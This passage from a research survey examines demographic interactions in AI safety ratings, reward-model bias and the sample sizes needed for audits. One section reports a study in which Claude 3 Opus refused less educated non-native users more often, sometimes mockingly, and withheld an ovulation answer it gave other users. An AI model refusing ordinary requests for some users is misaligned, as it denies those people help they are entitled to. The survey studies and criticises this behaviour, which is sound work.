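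The 53.5% figure converts the interaction coefficient alone, so it does not properly compare the two groups. The comparison also changes with the phase. East Asian raters shift upward by an additional 0.87 in the second phase and 0.70 in the third, which puts East Asian women level with White men or slightly above them. In the model, East Asian women are more lenient than East Asian men and White women are harsher than White men in every phase, because it assumes this contrast does not change between phases. The contrast rests on 24 East Asian raters, counting both men and women.

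Of the main model's 35 interactions between two demographic attributes, this is the only one whose 95% interval excludes zero. Chance alone could easily produce one such result among 35. Most of the other intervals are too wide to show that the interactions are small. South Asian women, for example, were 0.45 harsher than the additive forecast, with an interval from −0.14 to 1.04.

The intervals are widest for the smallest groups. Only ten raters were Indigenous, although at the average rate they would have supplied about 4,000 ratings. The interval for the interaction between being Indigenous and being a woman runs from −1.08 to 1.33, which allows a large effect in either direction. The data support slightly stronger conclusions about how the ten responded to different conversations, because each of them rated many. Their estimated chance of an unsafe rating rose from 20% for benign conversations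 to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. The interval for the difference between these increases excludes zero, but the finding still rests on ten people whom the study grouped together from several distinct peoples.

Only one rater was nonbinary, so no model could separate an effect of being nonbinary from that person's own habits. The published tables include no estimate of that effect.

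When a combination appears to have no raters in it, the intersectional model's estimate reflects little more than its prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data. The interaction between being multiracial and having an education classed as "other" is estimated at 0.00, with an interval from about −3.3 to 3.1. A shift of 3.1 would raise a 9% chance of an unsafe rating to 96%. For an empty cell, the model therefore gives the same central forecast as an additive model, with an interval so wide that it rules out almost nothing. The model pools information across raters and across conversations, but each interaction has its own fixed prior, so the model does not use the cells with many raters to estimate how large interactions usually are.

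### Recruiting for every cell

A study can avoid having too few people with rare combinations of attributes by recruiting for each combination separately. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) did this for DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. After quality checks, 637 raters remained. Each rated about 50 of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs on a five-point scale of harm to themselves and to others.

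Differences between single groups were modest. In a random pairing of a woman and a man, the woman gave the higher score for harm to herself with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, and the probability that a rater from the youngest group gave a higher score than one from the oldest was 0.503.

Rastogi and colleagues studied combinations of attributes by dividing the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A value above 1 means members judge more like each other than like outsiders. The value was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole and 1.04 for raters aged 18 to 27, but 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27 and 1.30 for Black raters aged 28 to 43. The last two were the only ones of the 31 pairings of attributes that stayed statistically significant after correction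 for multiple tests. No combination of gender and age was significant even without the correction.

Young Black raters evidently share a view of these images that is hard to see in the broader groups, but this need not mean that race and age interact. If being Black and being young each raised harm scores by a fixed amount, young Black raters' scores would also be further from everyone else's. The index includes no comparison with what an additive model would predict, although data this balanced would make that prediction easy to compute.

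DIVE included only raters who lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. It also put everyone aged 44 or over in one group, so it cannot show whether a rural 80-year-old judges differently from a 45-year-old in a city. Extending the method to 4,096 cells, with 21 raters per cell, would require about 86,000 people.

Models may not judge as the raters in a cell do, even when the cell has many raters. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models with people who had rated online comments for offensiveness. They summarized each rater by how far the models' predictions diverged from that person's labels, and each model in the same way, using only the predictions that no human rater had shared. They then counted how many raters in each of the ten largest cells of gender,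 age and world region were among the quarter of all raters most similar to the model.

When the model summaries were built from three other datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa always had the lowest share, at 21% to 22%, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest, at 28% to 29%. The group of sub-Saharan men was also the largest, with 169 raters, so Lai and colleagues argue that the misalignment comes from the text the models were originally trained on and that adding raters will not fix it.

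The evidence for this is weak. If similarity were unrelated to demographics, each cell's share would be about 25%, with a standard error of 3.3 points for 169 people. The lowest share is only about one standard error below that. Agreement across models and datasets adds little, because every comparison uses the same raters. When the model summaries came from the same dataset as the raters, the pattern did not hold, and for one model the sub-Saharan men's share was above 25%.

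### Interactions in larger datasets

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) searched for interactions in four datasets of hate speech and offensive or toxic comments. They gave every effect a horseshoe prior, which pulls small and uncertain effects strongly toward zero but leaves large, clear ones nearly unchanged. They counted an effect as having "survived" if its 90% interval still excluded zero.

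In the two datasets analyzed in full, with 262 and 1,385 raters, no rater attribute remained a predictor of ratings on its own. In the larger dataset, the combination of age and political ideology did. Older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. These opposite age effects largely cancel when averaged, so an additive model would miss the pattern.

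A third dataset had 4,309 raters from many countries. Maurer and colleagues split them at random into halves with similar demographics and fitted a model to each. The surviving effects included interactions between being Egyptian and age, and between being Egyptian and perceived social status. But only about half of all surviving effects appeared in both halves, even though each half had over 2,000 raters judging the same comments. Interactions found in one sample of this size are therefore tentative until checked in another.

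The method is also biased toward finding few effects. A horseshoe prior shrinks moderate interactions in small cells to near zero, so failing to detect one is weak evidence that it is absent.

### Harshness and preference

These studies mostly measure how harshly people rate, while a reward model learns which of two responses people prefer. If one group rates every response half a point more dangerous than another group does, both groups still rank any two responses the same way, and the half point cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula.

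The differences that matter for preference training are those that depend on content. In the dataset that Maurer and colleagues split in half, roughly 40% of surviving effects were interactions between a rater attribute and a feature of the text. For example, women tended to give higher toxicity ratings to comments with slurs about prostitution. In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews by small panels. They found 24 to 28 images in the "bias" category, out of 450, that panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would probably flag and panels of everyone else would pass.

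In a rare cell, two attributes together may also change how people react to particular content in a way that neither does alone. An example is the older rural users described earlier, for whom the specialist is a long drive away. Testing for this requires an interaction among the two attributes and the content, which neither Homan and colleagues nor Maurer and colleagues included.

There is little evidence on people's actual choices between AI responses. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people chose between a chatbot's harmful answer and a version edited to reduce the harm. Most preferred the edited version, and the analysis found no statistically significant effect of location, language or experience. Native speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the edited version. Because even a difference that large was not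 statistically significant, the study is too imprecise to show that language has no effect.

An additive model is therefore a reasonable first guess at how harshly people with a rare combination of attributes will rate. It is still largely untested as a predictor of which response they prefer.

### How much demographics predict at all

Recent work finds that single attributes explain little of the disagreement between raters, so interactions between attributes can explain little too. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement about the same item was associated with any one attribute in three datasets, including DICES. The largest share was 6.2%, and the largest in DICES was 1.7%. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage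 points more often than two from different groups.

The DICES coefficients show a similar pattern. In the intersectional model, raters with identical recorded attributes still differ in harshness, with a standard deviation of 0.81. This standard deviation is over three times the gap between White men and White women, and slightly larger than the interaction for East Asian women.

Ratings often depend more on the item than on the rater. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in labels for sexist tweets to differences between the tweets, which leaves 8% for demographics and everything else. That share depends on the choice of items. DIVE favored images that earlier raters had disagreed on, and agreement among its raters was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

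Raters' attitudes tend to predict their judgments better than census categories do. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measured the association between raters' traits and how they labeled posts about American elections, on a scale from 0 to 1. Political ideology reached 0.27 for whether a rater labeled a post as speculation, while area of residence and education stayed at or below about 0.15 for every label.

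### Are demographic cells the wrong unit?

Findings like these support the more basic objection that sorting people into demographic cells, however finely, is the wrong way to predict what they want. Inferring an individual's view from a group's average is known as the *ecological fallacy*. In the lynching-tree conversation, for example, about seven of the 23 Black raters did not call the reply unsafe, so a system that treated every Black user as holding the majority view would be wrong about those seven.

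In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict individual raters' labels. Telling the model which rater it was predicting, so that it could learn from that person's other labels, usually worked better than giving it the person's demographics. More detailed profiles did not seem to close the gap. People also vary widely in what they ask of AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 1,500 PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness, requested by 49%, was the only value that at least a quarter of them asked for, and they meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to state unpopular views.

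Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, dispute this pessimism. They argue that earlier experiments used one attribute at a time and that full combinations carry much more information. They scored predictions of individual labels by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found. On hate speech, a model given only the text scored 0.42, and their model with full demographic profiles scored 0.73. On toxic comments, the scores were 0.49 and 0.65.

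Part of that gain has other explanations. The text-only model learned from majority votes, while the demographic model learned from individual labels, so the models differed in more than their access to demographics. Nearly all the raters in the hate speech test set also appeared in the training set. A profile of seven attributes may fit only one or two of them, in which case the model can learn one person's habits while appearing to learn a group's. To show that combinations of attributes carry information about new people, the test would have to use raters the model had never seen.

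Wang and colleagues offer a better reply to the objection. They divide each judgment into a baseline for the item, a shift associated with the rater's demographics, and a remainder specific to the rater. Averaging $n$ people's judgments reduces the variance of the remainder from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/n$ but leaves the demographic shift. In their experiments, giving language models demographic information barely improved predictions for individuals but improved estimates of group and population averages.

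A difference between groups can also be large enough to change a decision while explaining only a small share of the variation in ratings. Suppose half of all raters call a reply offensive, and the raters form two equal groups. If group membership explains 1.7% of the variation, the groups' rates differ by 13 percentage points (43.5% and 56.5%). If it explains 6.2%, they differ by 25 points. In both cases the groups have opposite majorities, even though knowing a person's group barely helps to predict their answer. A developer who knows nothing else about a user has to rely on these averages, but one with a record of the user's own choices should rely mainly on that record.

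This defense works best for large groups, because averaging removes personal variation only if there are enough people. In a group of five raters, the standard error of the rate is about 22 points, well above the 13-point gap in the example.

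## How trained models treat users with several traits at once

Researchers can test how a trained model treats users with a rare combination of attributes even if they can't recruit any. They describe such a user in the prompt and compare the model's answers with its answers to other described users. However, the results depend on how they word the descriptions.

### Biographies before exam questions

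*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports an early test of this kind on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question, preceded by a short biography of the user except in a control condition. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The questions were 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ.

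On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 were all less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the control condition, which had no user biography. Accuracy fell most for users who were both. Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% in the control condition. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise. When Claude refused less educated users, its language was condescending or mocking 44% of the time. It declined to tell one such user when ovulation occurs, a question it answered correctly for all the other users.

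Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that RLHF is partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and training may discourage a model from answering people it could mislead. The study can't test either idea, because it did not compare any model before and after preference training.

The biographies are a second weakness, because the four people they describe differ in gender, nationality and hobbies as well as in education and English. The less educated native speaker is Jimmy from a small town in Texas, who writes that "my talkin' ain't always proper", and the less educated non-native speaker is Alexei from a Russian village. Their educated counterparts are a neuroscientist in Boston and an astrophysicist from Mumbai. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the generated biographies are stereotyped and may exaggerate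 the results.

### Is the drop more than the sum of two effects?

A user with two disadvantages would get the worst answers even if the two effects simply added up. The published percentages for Claude can be used to check whether they do. In the table, the forecast for less educated foreigners is based on the figures for the other three groups, as in the *Gender Shades* example. The interaction is the observed figure minus that forecast.

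| Claude 3 Opus (%) | Educated American | Educated foreigner | Less educated American | Forecast for less educated foreigner | Observed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 10.9 | +7.4 |
| SciQ accuracy, first set | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 69.3 | −23.1 |
| SciQ accuracy, second set | 95.1 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 89.0 | 80.0 | −9.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, first set | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 66.2 | −8.7 |
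| TruthfulQA accuracy, second set | 79.7 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 73.6 | +4.6 |

In the accuracy rows, the foreigner is Iranian. The first set has one biography per cell, and the biographies in each pair have the same hobbies and nearly the same wording apart from education. Each cell in the second set averages the results for two biographies, a man's and a woman's, that differ only in name.

The two traits' effects on refusals are clearly not additive. Neither being foreign nor having little education made Claude refuse much more often, but together they tripled the rate. Adding the effects in log-odds also gives too low a rate, 3.4%, so the choice of scale doesn't matter here. The accuracy figures don't independently support this, because a refusal also counts as an incorrect answer.

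The size of the interaction in accuracy depends heavily on which set of biographies is used. On the same SciQ questions, it is 23 points with one set and 9 with the other. On TruthfulQA it changes sign, so the less educated Iranian in the second set got more accurate answers than the additive forecast predicted.

GPT-4's interactions in the first set are small (−1.4 points on SciQ and +0.6 on TruthfulQA). Llama 3's interaction on SciQ is −17.8 points, but mostly because the model did surprisingly badly for the educated American (67.4%), barely better than for the less educated Iranian (66.0%). An interaction therefore doesn't by itself mean that the group at the intersection fares much worse than everyone else.

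A proper test has to account for chance in the choice of both questions and biographies. With 1,000 questions per cell, the choice of questions gives Claude's SciQ interaction a standard error of about 2 points, far too small to explain a gap of 23 points. The variation from the choice of biographies can't be estimated, because each cell has only one.

Suppose that accuracy varies between biographies of the same kind of user with a standard deviation of $s$, and that each of the four cells has $m$ biographies. Leaving aside the noise from questions, the standard error of the interaction is

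$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If $s$ is 5 points, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 10 points with one biography per cell. A study would need about 32 biographies per cell, or 128 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction. Detecting a main effect of the same size would require only about eight per cell, because its standard error is half as large.

### An audit with an additive baseline

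*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on this larger scale. The paper objects to a common rule in audits of language models, under which auditors report an intersectional effect whenever a combination fares worse than each of its attributes alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than a reference group and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add up, Muslim women are 5 points from the reference group ($\sqrt{3^2+4^2}$), farther than either group alone, and auditors following the rule would report an intersectional effect.

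Rahul and colleagues tested the rule on 150 artificial datasets that contained main effects but no interactions. With its usual significance test, the rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs of attribute values in each dataset. Their own method fits an additive model to all the attributes and tests whether a pair differs from the model's prediction by more than chance would explain. It flagged an average of 0.09 pairs per dataset. It was less reliable when they rounded the answers to a rating scale, because rounding creates small interactions.

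They then asked 13 open models to rate 10,000 invented Indian people on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. The descriptions covered gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste, in 50 everyday settings. Their additive test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs (3.0%), while the common rule flagged 52 (7.1%). Only about nine pairs were on both lists, so the common rule also misses interactions that the additive test detects.

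In every model, the strongest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. A further test changed only the labels in otherwise identical descriptions and found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. The main test had too few people with the relevant combinations of caste and class to look for that interaction.

These results suggest that most pairs of attributes have additive effects on a model's judgments, with a few marked exceptions, which is mildly encouraging for rare combinations. However, the models were rating a described person, not answering that person's question, and a model that overestimates someone's anxiety may still give them good advice. The audit also covered only pairs, so it can't show whether some interactions appear only when three attributes occur together.

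### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Poole-Dayan and colleagues' full design on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied only the quality of the user's English. They had a language model translate real Chinese prompts for writing tasks into English, with each prompt translated at several levels of quality in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling). They gave 5,000 English prompts to 34 open-weight models.

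Another language model, given a good translation of the request for reference, judged the responses on a five-point scale. A one-point improvement in one aspect of the prompt, rated from 1 to 4, was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality, so going from the lowest to the highest rating on that aspect would add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes but did reproduce weak organization and limited vocabulary.

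This design is closer to ordinary use than supplying a biography, because few people introduce themselves before asking for help with an email. However, the judge's scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of two human raters. Zhou and colleagues' results support the finding that less fluent users get worse answers, but the prompts did not vary education or country, so the results don't test the finding that the effect is larger for less educated users.

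Two other studies combine attributes. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) measured how empathetic models' responses were to users of different ages, genders and cultures. Each attribute's effect was smaller when the others were also present. But the study averaged each effect over all combinations of the other attributes, and that average can shrink even if the effect grows sharply for one combination.

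*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added attributes to existing fairness tests, for example changing "female employee" to "older female employee". On tasks with a correct answer, the ten models tested made new errors on some items and stopped making errors on others, so overall scores could hide much of the change. The study compared each item with its single-attribute version but did not forecast the combined result by adding the separate effects of each attribute, so a change for the older female employee could come from her age alone.

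### Biases in reward models

Some of these differences may come from the reward model, and the policy can amplify even small differences. Recent tests of reward models have mostly varied one attribute at a time.

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer, and Yang converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's opinions depended mainly on the model, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Adding instructions to the prompt did not steer the models away from these biases.

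The models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best. Each reported group is defined by only one attribute, so these results don't establish that the models match less educated Southerners best of all. Yang's method could handle combined groups if the survey had enough people in them.

Part of the agreement between models may also be an artifact of the measure. A reward model that scores all answers about equally produces nearly even probabilities, which resemble the spread of answers in any group whose members disagree a lot. Such a group could rank high with several models even if none of them scores its views higher than others.

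*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and preference-trained policies. In one test, a model chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short text. Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, preferred the anti-stereotypical one 60% of the time for religion, 57% for race, 42% for profession and 36% for gender, although its overall rate of 49% looks neutral.

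Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test, tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more often, but not gender stereotypes. The associations for race and religion largely disappeared among models built on the same base model, so they may reflect differences between model families more than reward model quality.

Skywork-8B's tendencies on race and gender are opposed for a text about a Black woman. They might cancel out, one might outweigh the other, or the combination might trigger a stereotype specific to Black women. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test combinations of categories, and they list intersectional effects among the things their measures do not fully cover.

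### The same response for different people

A reward model may give one group's responses higher scores because those responses are better. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, ruled this out by keeping the response fixed and changing only the person in the prompt. They chose requests for which race and gender should be irrelevant, such as one for cooking instructions, and wrote a Black and a White version or a female and a male version of each. A language model wrote 16 responses to each version, and a newer Skywork reward model scored every response under both versions. The comparison used only responses with no demographic words to swap, so the text was the same for both people.

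On average, the same text scored 0.24 points higher with the White version of the prompt than with the Black version, and 0.24 points higher with the male version than with the female version. The racial gap was 0.33 points for responses generated from the White version and 0.15 points for those generated from the Black version.

Demir and colleagues divide this gap into two parts. The average of the two gains, 0.24, is a constant bonus for the White prompt. Half the difference between them, 0.09, is a bonus for scoring a response under the prompt it came from. The corresponding bonus for gender is 0.15.

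The constant bonus has no effect under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method they used. In GRPO, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every response to the White prompt scores 0.24 higher, the average also rises by 0.24, and the subtraction removes the bonus. The responses to the Black prompt form a separate group, and GRPO never compares the two groups.

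A bonus for tailored content does not cancel when GRPO subtracts the average reward, because some responses to a prompt are more tailored than others. Suppose a woman asks for investment advice and the policy writes four equally good responses, each worth 2.00 points. Two of them adapt the advice to her gender, and the reward model gives those two an extra 0.15. The average is now 2.075 and the standard deviation 0.075, so GRPO gives the tailored responses a score of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes tailored responses more likely, and it may favor a different kind of response when a man asks the same question. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny bonus produces the same scores if the responses are otherwise equal. The bonus has less effect when they also differ in quality.

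A bonus for tailoring would also cancel if all four responses earned the same amount. The measured bonuses of 0.09 and 0.15 matter because they indicate that the reward model scores tailored content higher, even where race and gender are irrelevant.

Demir and colleagues also tested a model before and after reinforcement learning, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not do. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate answers in conversations that never referred to people. They then ran 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO on prompts for which race or gender should not matter. The reward rose, but the model did worse than the starting model on all four measures of equal treatment. It was more likely to change its advice, its tone or its assumptions about a person's abilities because of race or gender, and to comment on these attributes needlessly.

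This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning from a preference model can make unequal treatment worse. It comes from one small model and one reward model, with language models as the judges. The initial training also removed as much bias as possible, so the change may be larger than in a typical model.

As a remedy, Demir and colleagues score both sets of responses under the same prompt. For the female version of a request, they take the responses to the male version, swap the gendered words, and score them alongside the responses to the female version. Training then penalizes any gap between the two average scores. This slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it.

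Their prompt pairs change the person's race or gender, but never both. A model could treat women like men and Black users like White users whenever the prompt gives only one of these attributes, and still treat Black women differently. To detect this, each pair would also have to state the person's other attributes. For example, one pair would compare a Black woman with a Black man, and another would compare a White woman with a White man.

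### Asking a model to judge as someone else

A developer with no raters who have a particular combination of attributes might give a language model that demographic profile and ask it to supply the ratings. This tests how well the model predicts the group's judgments, and a model that predicts them poorly can still serve the group's members well. But if developers train on these simulated ratings, the prediction errors become part of the reward model.

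In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave 23 open models profiles with one or two attributes and had them rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They then compared the predicted spread of ratings with that of real raters from the group described in the profile, using a score where 1 means a perfect match.

On offensiveness, giving instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) a profile usually made them worse at representing minority groups. Compared with no profile, the match fell by 0.035 for women, 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. The drop for Black women was the largest in the study, but it was smaller than the other two drops combined (0.109), so it doesn't suggest that combining the traits caused extra harm. This comparison is rough because each figure uses a different group of raters as its target.

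The models seem to have relied on stereotypes about who takes offense. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but a Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared eleven of the models before and after instruction tuning, averaging the results over three tasks. Profiles improved the match for every group before tuning. After tuning, they still improved it for White raters and men but worsened it for Black and Asian raters and women. RLHF may not be the cause, because instruction tuning includes imitation as well as preference training. The earlier results also may not mean that the untuned models represented the groups better, since their offensiveness ratings were too high to begin with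 and the profiles happened to lower them.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes, up to nine at once, on five small open models and five tasks, including rating toxicity and politeness. Agreement with human raters was usually highest with three or fewer attributes, and never with the full profile. For Mistral-7B, adding LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised agreement on toxicity from 0.276 to 0.323, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.2-3B, adding race lowered agreement on politeness from 0.349 to 0.252.

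The full profile never performed best, but this is weak evidence on its own. Eight attributes can form 255 profiles, and only one contains all eight, so it would rarely come first even if all profiles were equally good. The peak at one to three attributes is more persuasive, because there are more profiles with four attributes (70) than with any other number. The full profile was also significantly harmful for most of the models on toxicity. On other tasks, though, some models did best with four or five attributes.

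The models tested had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may use detailed profiles better. For now, a full description of a missing rater looks like a poor substitute for that rater. A shorter profile sometimes helps, but which attributes to include depends on the model and the task. A developer can only find out by checking against real ratings, and there are none for a combination of attributes with no raters.

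## How many judgments a small group needs

If simulated raters are a poor substitute for real ones, a developer needs judgments from real people who have the rare combination of attributes. The number of judgments needed is easiest to work out for one combination that an auditor names in advance, because testing thousands of combinations at once requires stronger evidence about each.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a reward model is worse at predicting the choices of older rural raters who write in a second language. Suppose also that its true accuracy is 60% for these raters and 70% for everyone else.

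### The arithmetic for one cell

Score each judgment 1 if the reward model ranked the chosen response higher and 0 if it did not. If the chance of a 1 is $p$, a single judgment has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent judgments divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many judgments.

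When the auditor compares two separate groups, the variances add. A test at the 5% level reports a gap if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true gap, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass the test only half the time. For an 80% chance of passing (80% *power*), the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting the gap $d$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of judgments per group gives

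$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{d^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.24+0.21)}{0.10^2} \approx 350$$

Because the gap is squared, detecting 65% against 70% would take about 1,370 per group.

If the cell makes up 0.5% of a random sample, collecting 350 of its judgments requires about 70,000 in all. But using the tens of thousands of judgments from everyone else makes the comparison group's contribution to the error negligible. The table shows what different designs need for the same 80% power.

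| Design | From the cell | From others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, stopping at 350 from the cell | 350 | 69,650 | 70,000 |
| Random sample, using everyone | 190 | 37,800 | 38,000 |
| Direct recruitment, 1,000 others | 230 | 1,000 | 1,230 |
| Direct recruitment, equal groups | 350 | 350 | 700 |

A large comparison group almost halves the number of judgments needed from the cell, but that number stays above about 190 however large the comparison group is. Oversampling the cell saves far more judgments overall, because the auditor no longer has to collect 199 others to get each one from the cell.

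Finding out which of two responses a group prefers takes similar numbers of judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of $2.63/\delta^2$ judgments for 90% power, where $\delta$ is the distance from an even split. The older rural users described earlier chose the specialist 38% of the time, so $\delta$ is 0.12 and the rule gives about 180 judgments. Lee also applied the rule to Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Of the model pairs with at least 200 votes, 17.6% were within 10 points of an even split, so they needed more than 260 votes, often far more.

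### Sample sizes for fairness audits

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, extend the formula to unequal groups and to other measures of performance. The total sample is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{(\tau-U_{\text{tol}})^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{q}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{1-q}\right)$$

The two $z$ values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from above, $q$ is the first group's share of the sample, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the measure in each group. The auditor expects a gap of $\tau$ and will tolerate one of $U_{\text{tol}}$. A higher tolerance requires more data. For example, showing that a 10-point gap exceeds a tolerated 5 points takes four times as much data as showing that it exceeds zero.

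The split that requires the fewest judgments gives each group a share of the sample proportional to its standard deviation. In the running example, that puts 52% of the sample in the cell and requires almost as many judgments as equal groups would.

The choice of measure matters much more. Singh and colleagues trained a model to predict from American census data whether a person earned over $50,000, then calculated how many people an audit would need to detect gaps between its results for White and Black people. The model predicted a high income for 44% of White people and 35% of Black people, and detecting this 9-point gap would require 855 people. Detecting an 11-point gap in the true positive rate (the share of high earners the model identified) would require 1,379, even though that gap is larger. The share of low-income predictions that were correct differed by only 0.3 points, and detecting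 that gap would require 846,671.

These figures assume the best split between the groups. Black people made up about 7% of the data, so by the same formula a random sample would need about 3,400 people instead of 855.

Estimating the true positive rate takes more judgments because low earners don't count toward it. A safety audit has the same problem if it measures how many unsafe replies a reward model catches. If one reply in ten is unsafe, getting 350 useful judgments takes 3,500 replies. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which tests audit methods on synthetic health records, therefore uses the number of positive cases in the smaller group as the effective sample size.

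### Why interactions cost more

The audit so far tests whether the cell does worse than everyone else. Testing whether it does worse than its separate attributes predict is harder, because this interaction is the difference between two differences, as in the comparison of Claude's answers to four kinds of user.

Take a balanced two-by-two design, with $N$ judgments split equally among younger urban, younger rural, older urban and older rural raters. The main effect of age compares two halves of the data, while the interaction combines four quarters:

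$$\text{SE}_{\text{main}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N} \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{inter}} = \sqrt{4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as much data, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as much. Gelman (2023) derives this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. A planning table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* has the same ratios. For a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, it lists 664 participants to detect an interaction twice that size, 2,656 for one of equal size and 10,624 for one half as large.

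Suppose the reward model is on average 10 points less accurate for older raters. About 700 judgments give 80% power to detect this gap. If the gap is 7.5 points in cities and 12.5 in rural areas, the interaction is 5 points, and detecting it takes about 11,300 judgments. If there is no gap in cities and a 20-point gap in rural areas, the interaction is 20 points, and 700 judgments are enough. The interactions that would most mislead an additive model therefore need the fewest judgments to detect.

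Gelman guesses that a typical interaction is half the size of the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 shapes of interaction because the shape determines how large an effect to expect. It also describes interactions as often modest.

With only 700 judgments, the power to detect the 5-point interaction is 10%. Gelman shows that at this power, the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large, so here they would average about 17 points.

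The doubled standard error applies to a balanced design, where all four groups are the same size. In a typical preference dataset, three groups are large and one is tiny. The large groups give a precise additive forecast, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the tiny one. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 750 judgments from the tiny group, the same number needed to detect a 5-point gap between that group and a fixed benchmark.

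### More ratings or more raters

These figures are for independent judgments, but judgments by the same person are seldom independent, because a harsh rater tends to be harsh every time. The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, is the correlation between two ratings by the same rater, or equivalently the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between raters.

If a rater gives $m$ ratings, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average includes the covariance of every pair:

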